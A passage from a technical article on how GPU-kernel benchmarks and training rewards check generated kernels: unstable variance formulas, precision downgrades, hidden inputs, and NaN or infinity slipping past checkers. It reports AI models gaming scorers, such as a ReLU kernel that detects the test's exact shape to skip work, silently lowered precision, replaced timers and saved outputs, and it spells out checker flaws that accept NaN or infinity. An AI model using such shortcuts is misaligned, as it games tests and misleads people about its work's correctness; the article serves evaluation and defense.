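| Two-pass | 2 | u log₂n + (κu log₂n)² | 0.0000006 | 0.00004 |

On KernelBench's usual inputs, random numbers between 0 and 1, all three methods are accurate to at least five digits, so no sensible tolerance could separate them. On the shifted data, a bound of 60 guarantees nothing. Cook (2008), in *Comparing three methods of computing standard deviation*, tested three methods on a million random numbers. The one-pass formula did badly, and the other two did well.

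Subtracting a suitable constant from all the data repairs the formula without a second pass and takes only one extra subtraction per number. Any constant leaves the variance unchanged, and Chan and colleagues show that if the constant is a randomly chosen data point, the expected value of κ² is only 2.

### Why a speed reward favours the unstable formula

Normalisation does little arithmetic per number, so a kernel's running time depends mostly on how much data it moves to and from memory. A group of a million fp32 numbers takes up 4 MB, which is too much for the small, fast memory next to a GPU's processing units. A two-pass kernel therefore reads the data three times (for the mean, for the variance and to normalise) and writes it once. A one-pass kernel gets the mean and variance from the same read, so it makes three transfers instead of four and can be up to a third faster.

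Under the reward formula from *Kevin*, a two-pass kernel that matched the reference's speed would score 1.3, and a one-pass kernel a third faster would score 1.63. If the test inputs have a small mean, both kernels pass the correctness check, and training on that score would push the model towards the less stable one-pass formula.

The same argument is much weaker against Welford's algorithm, which also reads the data once for the statistics. Chan and colleagues count 4n multiplications and 3n additions for updating methods of this type, against n and 2n for the one-pass formula, but most of the extra arithmetic may add no time in a kernel limited by memory access. Pressure for speed doesn't force a model to use the unstable formula. *AlphaLab* (2026), which describes agents that optimise kernels for speed, reports a 91-fold speedup for a kernel that fuses LayerNorm with an addition and uses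 Welford's algorithm.

Generated kernels often still use the one-pass variance formula. The best LayerNorm kernel found by the search in *optimize_anything* (2026), which is 3.32 times as fast as PyTorch, accumulates a sum and a sum of squares in one read. A generated LayerNorm kernel in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025) also accumulates both sums. *KernelBench-Verified* says frontier models use the formula because it needs fewer passes over memory. That is plausible, but the models may just be copying a common formula. Chan and colleagues complained in 1983 that statistics textbooks often recommended it.

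### Hidden inputs in KernelBench-Verified

*KernelBench-Verified*, written by researchers at Meta and Stanford, measured how many kernels depend on easy inputs. The researchers prompted seven frontier models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to write kernels in a single turn, with five attempts per problem and no training. Each prompt included the code that generates the standard test inputs. The hidden tests multiplied those inputs by 3, by 0.01 and by −1 without changing their shapes, and a kernel had to pass on all of them.

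On 35 of the 250 problems (14%), at least one model's kernel passed the standard test but failed a hidden one. Of these, 26 are among the 100 single-operation tasks. Six of the 35 (2.4% of all problems) were also strongly affected by the paper's other correction, a faster PyTorch baseline, and the other 29 (11.6%) were not. A problem counts if any of the seven models failed on it, so the share of individual kernels that failed could be much lower.

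One of the failures looks numerical. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that applies the Swish function, adds a bias and then applies GroupNorm with the one-pass variance. Its largest error was below 0.0001 on the standard inputs, but rose to 0.236 on inputs that were tripled and 0.089 on inputs multiplied by 0.01. GroupNorm's outputs are typically around 1 in size, so the two larger errors are serious.

The paper attributes the first failure to cancellation at large magnitudes and the second to a variance close to zero. The one-pass formula is a weakness, but this explanation is incomplete. Tripling every number triples both the mean and the standard deviation, so κ and the relative error stay the same. The error rose at least 2,360-fold, which would require κ to be about 49 times larger. Swish and the bias don't scale in proportion to the input, so they could have changed the ratio of mean to spread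 before the normalisation step. Another fault in the kernel could also have contributed. The mean and spread at that point would help identify the cause, but the paper doesn't report them.

For the same reason, the hidden tests would miss the one-pass formula in a plain LayerNorm kernel. Random numbers between 0 and 1 have κ = 2, and multiplying them by 3, 0.01 or −1 doesn't change κ. *KernelBenchX* (2026) has a similar gap. It tests kernels on standard normal numbers and on a version with 0.1% of the values made 50 times larger, but both have a mean near zero, so κ is close to 1.

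Adding a constant to the inputs makes a much better test. With a mean of 1,000 and a variance of 1, the squares are near a million, where fp32 numbers are 0.0625 apart. The one-pass variance will then often be off by several percent. Rounding shifts the mean by only about 0.00003, so a well-written kernel should still pass at a tolerance of 0.001. A mean of 10,000 would work less well, because rounding the mean alone can shift every output by about 0.0005, and a strict tolerance would then reject good kernels.

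Some newer scorers choose inputs for each operation. *AutoKernel* (2026) tests normalisation kernels on data with almost no variance, which exposes the one-pass formula unless the mean is also close to zero. *RESOLVE* (2026) draws inputs from ten families of distributions, chosen to suit the operation.

### Failures that have nothing to do with rounding

One useful way to classify failures is by whether the candidate would be correct with unlimited precision. The one-pass variance would be correct, but many of the kernels that failed the hidden tests would still be wrong.

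The clearest example is GPT-5.5's kernel for ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves other numbers unchanged. The standard inputs are all positive, so the correct output is identical to the input. The kernel checked whether the input had the test's exact shape, 4,096 by 393,216, and if so returned it untouched, for a reported speedup of 374 times. On any other shape, it ran a real ReLU kernel. A shape check with a working fallback is fairly strong evidence that the model wrote the shortcut for the test. The shortcut is exactly right on positive inputs, so it would pass even with a tolerance of zero. On the negated inputs, its error is as large as 1.

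Negation caught more failures than either change of scale, for every model and at every level of difficulty. About 30% of the failures it caught also appeared under scaling. *KernelBench-Verified* doesn't report how many of the 35 problems involved rounding, but this pattern suggests that shortcuts relying on positive inputs account for most of the 35. Citing 14% as the rate of numerical instability would therefore be a mistake.

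Some wrong kernels passed all the hidden tests. A hinge-loss task multiplies each column of a 32,768 × 32,768 matrix by a label of 1 or −1 and averages the losses into one number. Kimi K2.6's kernel applied the labels to the rows instead and ran 8.3 times as fast as PyTorch. On the standard random inputs, averaging about a billion entries makes the two answers differ by only about 0.00001, so tightening the tolerance from 0.001 to 0.0001 would not have caught the mistake. A matrix whose columns have clearly different averages would expose it.

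Another kernel that passed is harder to call wrong. The task was a cumulative product, which multiplies each row's numbers together one by one and records every intermediate result. With inputs between 0 and 1, the product soon becomes too small for fp32 and turns into 0. GPT-5.5's kernel filled the output with zeros in advance and stopped each row when the product reached 0, for a speedup of 4.3 times. Two language models that audited the code flagged it as a hack, and the paper also classifies it as one. But 0 times any finite number is 0, so the kernel should match ordinary one-by-one fp32 multiplication unless an infinity or a NaN comes later in the row. The test inputs mainly affect its speed, because it can't skip anything in a row whose product never reaches 0.

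The researchers removed the test inputs and exact dimensions from the prompts for four tasks with surviving shortcuts, including these two, and the regenerated kernels no longer used the shortcuts. Four tasks are a small sample, though, and hiding the inputs is unlikely to prevent use of the one-pass variance formula, which a model can produce without any information about the test data.

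## Computing in lower precision to score as faster

In a precision downgrade, a candidate kernel uses a sound formula but computes it in a shorter number format than the task specifies. For example, if a task supplies fp32 inputs and expects fp32 outputs, the candidate might convert the inputs to fp16, do the arithmetic in fp16 and convert the result back to fp32. The output has the right data type and is close to the right answer.

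Shorter formats are faster for two reasons. An fp16 number takes two bytes instead of four, so a kernel that stores its intermediate results in fp16 moves half as much data. GPUs also have matrix units (NVIDIA calls them Tensor Cores) that multiply blocks of short-format numbers much faster than the ordinary arithmetic units multiply fp32 numbers. According to *KernelBench-Verified*, a large matrix product can run up to eight times as fast in TF32 as in ordinary fp32, and bf16 is twice as fast as TF32.

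Simple operations gain little from lower precision. A ReLU kernel must still read fp32 inputs and write fp32 outputs, so computing in a shorter format does not reduce data movement. Matrix products gain the most. Under the reward formula from *Kevin*, running eight times as fast as the reference would raise a matrix-product kernel's score from 1.3 to 8.3.

### What the tolerance catches

Suppose the correct output is 1.5004. The nearest fp16 number is 1.5, so a candidate that rounds its result to fp16 is off by 0.0004. With the absolute and relative tolerances both at 0.01, the check allows an error of 0.025 and the candidate passes. With both at 0.0001, it allows only 0.00025 and the candidate fails.

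Rounding to fp16 changes an output between 1 and 2 by at most about 0.0005. Roughly half of these outputs would still pass individually at KernelBench's fp32 tolerance of 0.0001, but the check requires every output to pass, so an array with more than a few dozen of them would almost certainly fail. The check therefore catches this kind of downgrade on outputs of ordinary size, but not when all the outputs are below 0.5, because the absolute tolerance then covers a single fp16 rounding.

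A candidate that rounds only its inputs is much harder to catch. In one KernelBench task, each output is a sum of 131,072 products of inputs between 0 and 1. Rounding the inputs to fp16 changes each product by roughly 0.0001, up or down. If the kernel adds the products in fp32, these errors mostly cancel, and a sum of about 32,768 is off by only about 0.03, while the tolerance of 0.0001 allows an error of 3.3. By the square-root rule of thumb, adding the products one by one in fp32 could itself cause an error of about 0.7, so with these inputs no sensible tolerance would separate this kernel from a full fp32 one.

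Inputs with mixed signs work better. With standard normal inputs, the outputs are typically a few hundred in size, but about 700 of the task's 65,536 outputs lie within 5 of zero. Rounding the inputs to fp16 shifts each output by about 0.1, while an fp32 kernel that added the products one by one would typically be off by about 0.002. For outputs near zero, even a tolerance of 0.01 allows an error of little more than 0.01, so the fp16 version fails and the fp32 version passes. A TF32 kernel would also fail, because it keeps the same number of significand bits as fp16.

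### Running totals that stop growing

The most dangerous place to use a short format is the running total of a long sum. A format with t significand bits, counting the unstored 1, can represent every whole number up to 2ᵗ but not the next one. If a program adds ones in bf16, the total stops growing at 256. The exact next total, 257, lies halfway between the bf16 numbers 256 and 258, and the standard rule rounds ties to the number whose last significand bit is 0, which is 256. The total stops at 2,048 in fp16, as in the earlier sum of 2048, 1 and 1, and at 16,777,216 in fp32.

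In the 131,072-product task, every product is below 1, so an fp16 total could never get past 2,048 and a bf16 total could never get past 256. The correct answer is about 32,768, so the error would exceed any tolerance in use. But real kernels rarely add everything into one total. A kernel might add 128 products at a time in fp16 and then combine the 1,024 partial sums in fp32. Each partial sum is only about 32, where neighbouring fp16 numbers are at most 0.03 apart, so no total stalls and the result easily passes at a tolerance of 0.01.

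Programmers normally keep the running total in fp32 even when the inputs have 16 bits. *Beyond atol and rtol* describes this as current practice for both sums and statistics such as the mean of a row. It avoids most of the accumulated error with little overhead. The GPU still reads the inputs from memory in 16 bits and keeps the total in registers next to the arithmetic units, so the total's extra two bytes add no memory traffic. They do take up register space, which limits how much work the GPU can do at once.

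Some libraries enforce this rule. The kernels in *rl-triton* (2026), which sum values over thousands of time steps for reinforcement learning, raise an error for any input that isn't fp32, because rounding errors build up in long bf16 sums. The library's advice is to run the neural network in bf16 and convert to fp32 just before the sum.

*CUDA-L2* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a model to write fp16 matrix-multiplication kernels, and calls fp16 and fp32 running totals "both valid choices" for fp16 inputs. One of its correctness tests fills the matrices with zeros and ones, so every output is a whole number. The kernel must match the reference exactly wherever the correct output is below 2,048, and the test ignores larger outputs. Because the terms are never negative, a total that ends below 2,048 stays below it throughout, and fp16 represents every step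 exactly. The test can therefore catch missing or misplaced terms but not the use of an fp16 total, because it ignores the outputs where that total would stall.

Su and colleagues instead penalize inaccuracy in the reward, which is the kernel's relative speed minus a constant times its largest absolute error against an fp32 reference. A less accurate kernel can still score higher if it is fast enough. Because the error is absolute, the penalty also depends on the size of the outputs. Between 4,096 and 8,192, neighbouring fp16 numbers are 4 apart, so even a perfectly rounded fp16 output can be off by 2 and incur a penalty.

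### How often agents lower the precision

*SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026), a paper from NVIDIA, counted precision downgrades across a whole benchmark of 235 kernel problems extracted from 124 AI models. Several prompted agents worked on each problem independently, and in later rounds new agents could see the accepted solutions and build on them. The agents' weights didn't change, but a downgrade that the scorer accepted in one round could spread to the next, as in evolutionary search.

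The scorer, together with a language model that read the code, rejected 589 submissions (14.5%) for exploits. The most common was precision downgrade, used in 259 kernels (6.4% of all submissions). A typical case computed an fp32 problem in fp16 and converted the result back. The other exploits were not numerical: 134 submissions replaced the timing functions, 100 hid work from the timer, 67 returned saved outputs, and a few used related timing or caching tricks.

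The 6.4% figure understates how often agents downgraded on fp32 problems, where they had the most to gain. Of the 235 problems, 79 are mainly in fp32. If submissions were spread evenly across problems and every downgrade was on an fp32 problem, about 19% of fp32 submissions were downgrades. This is a rough upper estimate, because agents can also downgrade a bf16 problem to an 8-bit format.

Lin and colleagues responded by tightening the tolerances. They gave each test case its own absolute tolerance, relative tolerance and minimum share of outputs that must match. For bf16 and fp32 problems, they ran the reference repeatedly on random inputs, found the absolute tolerance it needed and multiplied that by 1.25. Setting the tolerance for each problem avoids much of the trouble with a single value such as 0.01. But because the tolerance is based on how much the reference varies, a correct kernel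 that adds numbers in a very different order could fall outside it.

They accept that some problems don't need all 32 bits, so a candidate may compute in a shorter format if its inputs and outputs have the specified data types and it meets the tight tolerances. The count of 259 therefore leaves out downgrades that this rule permits, which a stricter benchmark would have counted.

In *CuTeGen*, Saba, Li and colleagues (2026) used a stricter rule. They read every generated kernel and excluded any whose speedup came from computing in a lower precision than the reference. They compared their own kernel-writing agent with an earlier one, CudaForge, on 209 KernelBench tasks, running both on GPT-5 with no training. CudaForge had lowered the precision in 24% of the cases where it reported a speedup, often by multiplying in fp16 or bf16 while accumulating in fp32. Many of these kernels had passed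 KernelBench's random tests, which fits the matrix-product calculation above.

Saba and colleagues' own agent never lowered the precision. They attribute this partly to its prompts, which told the model at every stage to preserve precision. The two agents differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the instruction, but it suggests that many downgrades happen because nobody has told the model that precision matters. The researchers were also auditing a competitor, although they applied the same rule to both systems.

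There is less evidence from models under training. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) lists six kinds of reward hacking that appeared during reinforcement learning, and precision downgrade isn't one of them. In all six, the custom kernel is missing, unused or pointless. For example, the program calls PyTorch's own operation, or runs a kernel and ignores its result. The researchers looked for these hacks by tracing which code could run and by asking a language model to judge the program. Tracing would not flag an fp16 kernel, because it runs and does real work, so the list is only weak evidence that training didn't produce precision downgrades.

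### A reference that may use TF32

The reference's precision also affects the score. PyTorch can run fp32 matrix products in TF32 if the user changes one setting, but KernelBench normally times its reference in ordinary fp32. A generated kernel that calls NVIDIA's matrix library with TF32 switched on can therefore look several times faster without being better engineered.

*KernelBench-Verified* timed the reference again with TF32 enabled. This change and the paper's hidden tests reduced GPT-5.5's mean speedup from 1.43 to 0.88, so its kernels went from faster than PyTorch to slower on average. None of the seven prompted models had a mean speedup above 1 at any level of difficulty.

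Most of the drop came from TF32. On the level-2 tasks, which chain several operations together, the TF32 reference cut GPT-5.5's mean speedup from 1.67 to 0.88, and the hidden tests cut it further to 0.85. On the single-operation level-1 tasks, the hidden tests cut it from 1.37 to 1.17, and the TF32 reference then cut it to 0.90. These are geometric means, so the reductions multiply. On a logarithmic scale, TF32 accounts for about 95% of the drop at level 2 and about 62% at level 1. The researchers report the two corrections in opposite orders at the two levels, which may affect these shares slightly.

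TF32 had a large effect on a minority of tasks. At least one model's speedup fell by half or more on 59 of the 250 tasks, 37 of them in level 2. Activation functions and most other operations without a matrix product or convolution were unaffected.

We can't conclude that the original speedups came from precision downgrades. The researchers changed the reference's timing, not the generated kernels, so the measured speedup also fell for any kernel that did its matrix product in ordinary fp32. One probable example is GPT-5.5's kernel for a matrix product followed by four smaller operations, which ran at 0.21 times the speed of the TF32 reference. The researchers estimate that the reference took about 0.95 milliseconds, including 0.8 for the matrix product, so the kernel must have taken about 4.5 milliseconds.

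Their explanation, that merging the smaller operations saves too little time to matter, can't account for a kernel being nearly five times slower. Computing the matrix product in ordinary fp32 could, because that may take up to eight times as long as in TF32. If that is what happened, the kernel scored worse because it kept the precision that the task specified. The researchers acknowledge that their correction penalises models that use NVIDIA's library for the matrix product.

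Their bf16 experiment is a fairer comparison because the reference uses the fast matrix units by default in bf16, so a candidate gains nothing by switching them on. GPT-5.5's mean speedup on the level-2 tasks was 1.63 in bf16, compared with 0.85 against the TF32 reference. Models can apparently write faster kernels for these tasks when both sides start from the same precision. But part of the improvement arises because matrix products take half as long in bf16, which makes the time saved by merging the remaining operations a larger share of the total.

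### When a downgrade is legitimate

People disagree about whether a precision downgrade is cheating, and much of the disagreement is about what a task promises when it says "fp32".

Veit (2026) argues in *Kernel Contracts* that kernels should come with a written specification of the input formats, the format of the running total, the reference and the tolerance. Without one, even "FP8 kernel" is ambiguous. One such kernel might take 8-bit inputs, add in fp16 and return 8-bit outputs, while another adds in fp32 and returns bf16. Both can be called FP8 kernels, but their outputs can differ by about 1%. On this view, a kernel that silently uses a shorter format than the one specified violates the specification, however small its error is on the test inputs.

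The best argument for this view is that tests cover few inputs. Veit gives the example of an attention kernel that silently computes its softmax in fp16 instead of fp32. It passes casual checks but fails when the softmax inputs are large. Someone who asked for fp32 may need it for inputs the tests don't cover. Saba and colleagues make a similar argument about deployment, where small losses of accuracy can make a larger system unreliable without anyone noticing.

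The other view is that a kernel should be judged only by its error in practical use. fp32 is PyTorch's default, so a task may specify it only because nobody chose another format. Many production models don't use it. Among the problems Lin and colleagues extracted, bf16 was the main format in 46% and fp32 in 34%. If an fp16 kernel gives equally useful results, rejecting it wastes time and energy.

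Numerical programmers also lower precision openly. *Precision autotuning for linear solvers via contextual bandit-based RL* (2026) describes a system that learns which stages of an equation solver can run in fp16 or fp32 instead of fp64. It estimates how sensitive each problem is to error and tends to use fp64 throughout for problems harder than those it trained on. Choosing the format is the task here, so a shorter format that meets the accuracy target is a success.

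A kernel test can't easily measure "error in use". *RealisticTritonBench* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a generated kernel that passed all its unit tests but lowered a large language model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The original kernel added its terms in a fixed order, but the generated one split the sum among threads and added the parts in whatever order they finished, so its output varied slightly between runs. It also rounded partial sums to the output's format, whereas the original always rounded them to bf16. Huang and colleagues say the differences were tiny in each call but built up over dozens of layers and thousands of generation steps.

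The generated kernel may have been more precise than the original, because it kept more digits of each partial sum if the output was in fp16 or fp32. A model may work best with the rounding it already has, so a kernel can be closer to the true value and still be a worse replacement. *Beyond atol and rtol* mentions a similar case in the Liger-Kernel library, where developers changed a kernel that had been more accurate than the standard implementation. The paper therefore distinguishes accuracy, which is closeness to the intended mathematics, from parity, which also requires reproducing some of the trusted program's rounding steps.

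Huang and colleagues built a benchmark of 31 tasks from real code changes to PyTorch, vLLM and SGLang to test kernels in use. The scorer puts each generated kernel into the original software, runs the unit tests, checks the language model's accuracy and measures how quickly it responds. Lowering precision fails the accuracy test if it harms the model, and gains little if it speeds up the kernel only in isolation. It still raises the score if it saves time without measurable harm, as someone who cares only about error in use would want.

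Across the five models tested, all prompted and working through an agent, an average of 47.65% of the kernels that passed every unit test kept the language model's accuracy intact. The figure is worrying, but the samples are small. For three of the five models, the percentages imply only 9, 11 and 12 kernels. The failures also have several causes besides precision. An accuracy benchmark can miss failures too, because a kernel that preserves scores on school mathematics could still fail on other work. Training may require scores for many thousands of kernels, and running a whole language model for each one would take a lot of compute.

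*CANN Bench* (2026), a benchmark for kernels on Huawei's AI processors, is closer to the contract view. It describes taking the ratio of the kernel's error to that of a CPU program running in the same precision, so that error the format makes unavoidable cancels out. An fp32 kernel that rounds its output to fp16 would stand out, because the unit roundoff of fp16 is 8,192 times that of fp32.

Task authors could avoid much of this dispute by stating which formats a candidate may use for its inputs, products and running totals, and by timing the reference under the same rules. If TF32 is allowed, both programs should be able to use it. An author who cares only about how accurate the output is in practice could instead allow any format and set an accuracy target.

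Specifying the formats is probably safer for a training reward, since the scorer tests only a small sample of the inputs the kernel will later receive. But a rule in the prompt isn't enough when breaking it earns a higher score. Comparing outputs on positive inputs won't reveal a matrix product that rounds its inputs to fp16, so the scorer also needs mixed-sign inputs or a check of the code. An audit covered later tested generated kernels for fp32 running totals.

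## Overflow, infinity and NaN in the check and in the candidate

Floating-point arithmetic can produce infinities and NaNs as well as rounding errors. These values don't follow the usual rules of comparison, so a scorer can accept them by mistake however tight its tolerance is.

### How a check accepts NaN

Every ordered comparison with NaN is false, so `NaN > 1` and `NaN <= 1` are both false. Two checks that look equivalent can therefore give opposite verdicts.

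```python
def check_a(error, limit):
    if error > limit:
        return False      # reject
    return True           # accept

def check_b(error, limit):
    return error <= limit
```

If the candidate returns NaN, its error is also NaN, and the comparisons in check_a and check_b are both false. As a result, check_a skips the rejection and accepts the candidate, while check_b rejects it. The two functions agree on every ordinary number, so a developer who tests only ordinary wrong answers won't notice the difference. A candidate that returns only NaNs passes check_a even with a limit of zero.

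It is safer to state the condition for passing and reject everything else. NetBSD's maths library tests (in a copy hosted by TU Dortmund) fail a result unless it equals the expected value or its relative error is within the limit. Functions that should return NaN have a separate test.

Programmers make this mistake outside scorers as well. *Verifying Floating-Point Programs in Stainless* (2026) examined 103 functions with a tool that proves properties of programs. Nine of them compared floating-point numbers, and none of the nine handled NaN properly. Two returned a valid-looking result for a NaN input. A comment in one of those two shows that the programmer assumed a false comparison meant the input was in range.

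### Maximums and averages that drop NaN

Many scorers reduce the errors to one number, such as the largest or the mean, and compare it with the limit. A NaN can disappear in this step, and then even check_b accepts the candidate. A loop that updates its maximum only "if error > worst" never records a NaN. With a NaN, the result of Python's built-in max depends on the order of its arguments, so max(0.0, nan) gives 0 while max(nan, 0.0) gives NaN. NumPy's nanmean is designed to skip NaNs, so a candidate that gets one output right and returns NaN for the other 999 has a mean error of 0.

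The C FAQ's *What's a good way to check for "close enough" floating-point equality?* recommends a function that divides the difference between two numbers by the larger magnitude. It chooses the larger by returning a if a > b and b otherwise, so if a is NaN and b is a correct answer of 0, it chooses 0. To avoid dividing by zero, the function then reports no difference between NaN and 0.

Evolutionary search can also fail when the score is NaN. If the first candidate scores NaN and the program replaces its best candidate only when a new score is greater, no later candidate can replace the first. The evaluator in *RadonBench* (2026), a benchmark for search methods in geometry, avoids this by checking that all returned coordinates are finite whole numbers before it computes a score.

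The reward formula from *Kevin* multiplies the speedup by 0 if the candidate is wrong. If a faulty timer gives a running time of 0 and the speedup becomes infinite, the product is NaN instead of 0. The training algorithm compares the 16 scores for a task, so a single NaN can make all of them unusable.

### How a check accepts infinity

The closeness test from the first section has a different weakness if a developer writes it by hand.

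```python
def close(ref, cand, atol=0.01, rtol=0.01):
    return abs(ref - cand) <= atol + rtol * abs(cand)

close(1.0, float("inf"))   # True
```

If the candidate returns infinity, the difference and the allowance are both infinite, and the check passes because infinity is less than or equal to infinity. A candidate could therefore pass by returning infinity for every output. This happens because the function scales the allowance by the candidate's value. If it used the reference's value instead, the allowance would be 0.02 and infinity would fail.

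Scaling the tolerance by the larger of the two values has the same effect. *Floating-point comparisons*, part of the manual for the binary-star simulator COMPAS, gives such a function, and by its formula infinity equals every finite number. COMPAS isn't a scorer, but a scorer could easily contain the same line.

KernelBench passes the candidate's output second, so the formula alone would accept infinity there too. PyTorch prevents this by applying the formula only when both values are finite, according to its *torch.isclose*. Otherwise the two values must be equal, and NaN counts as equal to NaN only if the user asks for that. NumPy's isclose treats infinities and NaNs the same way. Before PyTorch's *Implements torch.isclose for complex tensors (#36456)* replaced it, an older version of the PyTorch code applied the formula first and then required each infinity in one array to match an infinity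 of the same sign in the other. A scorer that computes errors itself instead of calling isclose loses this protection.

Hand-written guards can also be too permissive. The test file *testtool.h* in libcerf, a library of mathematical functions, sets the error to zero whenever the computed and expected values are both non-finite. The test would therefore accept NaN where the right answer is infinity, or minus infinity where it is plus infinity.

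### Programming-contest checkers

Programming contest organisers have long scored numerical output from untrusted programs. Mirzayanov's *testlib.h*, a C++ library for writing contest checkers, handles non-finite values before applying any tolerance. If the expected answer is NaN, only NaN passes, and if it is infinite, only an infinity of the same sign passes. If it is finite, NaN and infinity both fail.

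The function that reads a contestant's number also rejects the text "nan", because it accepts only digits, signs, decimal points and the letter e. The library's range check, like check_a, rejects a number only if it is below the minimum or above the maximum, so a NaN that reached it would pass. The library's change log lists a past bug with NaN in the reading function.

A program can still cause overflow by printing 1 followed by 400 zeros, all of them permitted characters, which the checker reads as infinity in fp64. If the expected answer is also too large for fp64, the checker compares infinity with infinity and accepts. BluoCaroot (2024), in *problem with testlib.h readDouble*, reported that a standard checker which should reject relative errors above 10⁻⁹ accepted wrong answers whenever the output didn't fit in fp64. The library's comparison code also treats everything above 10³⁰⁰ as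 infinite, so it would accept 10³⁰¹ where the answer is 10³⁰⁵.

A kernel scorer has the same problem if its reference overflows. If the reference and the candidate both return infinity, the match doesn't show whether the candidate computed the right number, so the scorer should drop that input or compute the reference in a wider format.

### Kernels that hide a NaN

A candidate can also return an ordinary number where the reference returns NaN. CUDA's fmaxf returns the larger of two numbers, or the other number if one is NaN. A natural way to write ReLU is fmaxf(0, x), which turns a NaN input into 0, while PyTorch's relu returns NaN. Other ways to write ReLU give the same results on every ordinary number but can differ on NaN. The expression "x if x > 0, otherwise 0" gives 0 for NaN, while "0 if x < 0, otherwise x" gives NaN.

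If an earlier layer of a neural network overflows and outputs NaNs, PyTorch's relu passes them on, and they usually spread until the network's output or training loss is NaN and somebody investigates. The fmaxf kernel turns them into zeros instead, so the later layers compute normally and the overflow may go unnoticed.

In *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* (2026), two prompted models wrote softmax kernels, and a proof checker compared the kernels with a specification for all possible inputs. GPT-5-fast used fmaxf to find each row's maximum. The checker rejected all five attempts because the reference's maximum propagates NaN, while fmaxf drops it. Opus-5-fast implemented the reference's exact maximum from its first attempt and noted the difference from fmaxf in its comments.

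In softmax, though, the difference may not affect the output. A kernel that follows the usual formula still exponentiates the NaN entry and adds the result to the row's total, which makes every output in the row NaN anyway. ReLU has no later step that would restore the NaN.

### Is it a defect if nobody asked for NaN support?

Shah and Shrestha (2026), in *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, argue that a generated kernel has changed the operation if it returns an ordinary number where the PyTorch module it is supposed to replace returns NaN, even if someone thinks the change is an improvement. In their view, the module defines the task. They put NaNs and infinities at known positions in the inputs and required the non-finite outputs to match the reference's exactly in position and sign. Hiding a non-finite value was the most common fault they found in a set of generated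 kernels that had already passed another scorer.

According to *An Investigation on Numerical Bugs in GPU Programs Towards Automated Bug Detection* (2026), GPUs have no built-in exception handling for NaN and infinity, so programmers have to write their own checks. Bugs involving these values made up 12.1% of the paper's dataset. Without such a check, a NaN in the final output may be the only sign of an error.

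Shah and Shrestha had two such bugs in their own kernels. In one, an exponent overflowed. In the other, which appeared while they were training a 1.1-billion-parameter model, a decay factor that should have stayed below 1 drifted above it, and a running state grew until it produced a NaN near step 250. They noticed both bugs because their kernels passed the NaNs on.

Shah and Shrestha concede that a kernel's author may never have meant to support non-finite inputs. The usual benchmark inputs contain none, so neither the task nor its tests specify how to handle them. Dropping NaNs is also a legitimate operation. The floating-point standard defines the NaN-dropping maximum that fmaxf uses, which is useful when NaN marks a missing measurement.

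Tests with NaN inputs can reject correct kernels too. In *Test-Input Generation for Tensor Programs* (2026), inputs with added NaNs were among the best at exposing planted bugs, but they made correct kernels fail because the scorer rejected any output containing a NaN. The paper proposes accepting a NaN where the reference returns one for the same input, as Shah and Shrestha's verifier already does.

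The argument for calling a NaN mismatch a defect is strong when the kernel is a drop-in replacement, because the reference gives a definite answer and matching it often takes only a different comparison. The argument is weaker for a stand-alone program whose specification doesn't mention NaN. Even among drop-in replacements, a ReLU kernel that is wrong only for NaN is a much smaller problem than one that is wrong for ordinary numbers, so an error rate that combines the two is hard to interpret.

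### Overflow from finite inputs

Exponentials overflow even for small inputs. exp(12) is about 162,755, well above fp16's limit of 65,504, and exp(89) is about 4.5 × 10³⁸, above fp32's limit of 3.4 × 10³⁸. The table shows the results when an fp16 kernel applies softmax to a row containing 12 and 11, first directly and then after subtracting 12 from both.

| Input | exp(x) | Output | exp(x − 12) | Output after subtracting |
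|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | infinity | NaN | 1 | 0.731 |
| 11 | 59,872 | 0 | 0.368 | 0.269 |

In the direct version the total is infinite. Infinity divided by infinity is NaN, and 59,872 divided by infinity is 0. The standard fix is to subtract the row's largest value, m, from every input:

softmax(x)ᵢ = exp(xᵢ − m) / (exp(x₁ − m) + … + exp(x_d − m)).

Subtracting the row maximum m leaves the result mathematically unchanged, because it divides the top and bottom by exp(m). The largest exponential becomes 1, so none can overflow, and the total is at least 1. Very small terms may round to zero, but they were negligible compared with the largest one. The subtraction also prevents NaN in rows of large negative numbers. Without it, a row in which every input is −200 gives 0/0 in fp32.

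*MKEvolve* (2026), a paper on a system of kernel-generating agents, lists softmax without max subtraction as a bug. KernelBench's softmax inputs can't expose it, because they lie between 0 and 1. Standard normal inputs practically never expose it either, because exponentials overflow only above about 11 in fp16 and 89 in fp32. Adding 100 to every input exposes the bug in fp32 kernels, because it makes every exponential overflow in the unsafe version but leaves the correct softmax unchanged.

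A reward for speed can favour the unsafe version, as with the one-pass variance. A simple safe kernel reads each long row an extra time to find the maximum, so the unsafe one can be up to a third faster. A more efficient safe kernel computes the maximum and the total in one read, rescaling the total whenever a larger number appears, so a model can get most of the speed safely.

Shah and Shrestha also found a kernel for RMSNorm, which divides numbers by their root mean square, that returned NaN when its input contained values of 10⁶. It had passed KernelBench's test at both the original and the tightened tolerance. The kernel may have converted these values to fp16, which turns 10⁶ into infinity, and then divided infinity by infinity.

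### Integers that wrap around

A signed 32-bit integer can't exceed 2,147,483,647. Adding 1 to that number on a GPU normally wraps it around to −2,147,483,648. Kernels use integers to compute the memory location of each array element, so a large array can overflow those integers.

The array in KernelBench's softmax task has 1,610,612,736 elements, few enough to index with signed 32-bit integers. With twice as many rows, a kernel that uses 32-bit indices would overflow and calculate negative positions for part of the array. A scorer that tests only the original shape can't detect this bug.

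*Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) reports index overflow in kernels used to detect hardware errors. On a 65,536 × 65,536 matrix, which has 2³² elements, four kernels crashed with illegal memory accesses, and the indices had to be widened to 64 bits. In an even larger array, the wrapped indices become valid again, so a kernel could write element 2³² over element 0 without any error message.

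Integer overflow can also make the scorer accept a wrong answer. The absolute value of −2,147,483,648 doesn't fit in a signed 32-bit integer, so NumPy returns the negative number unchanged. If the correct answer is 0 and the candidate returns −2,147,483,648, the "absolute error" is negative and passes any tolerance.

### An early case and the lack of recent ones

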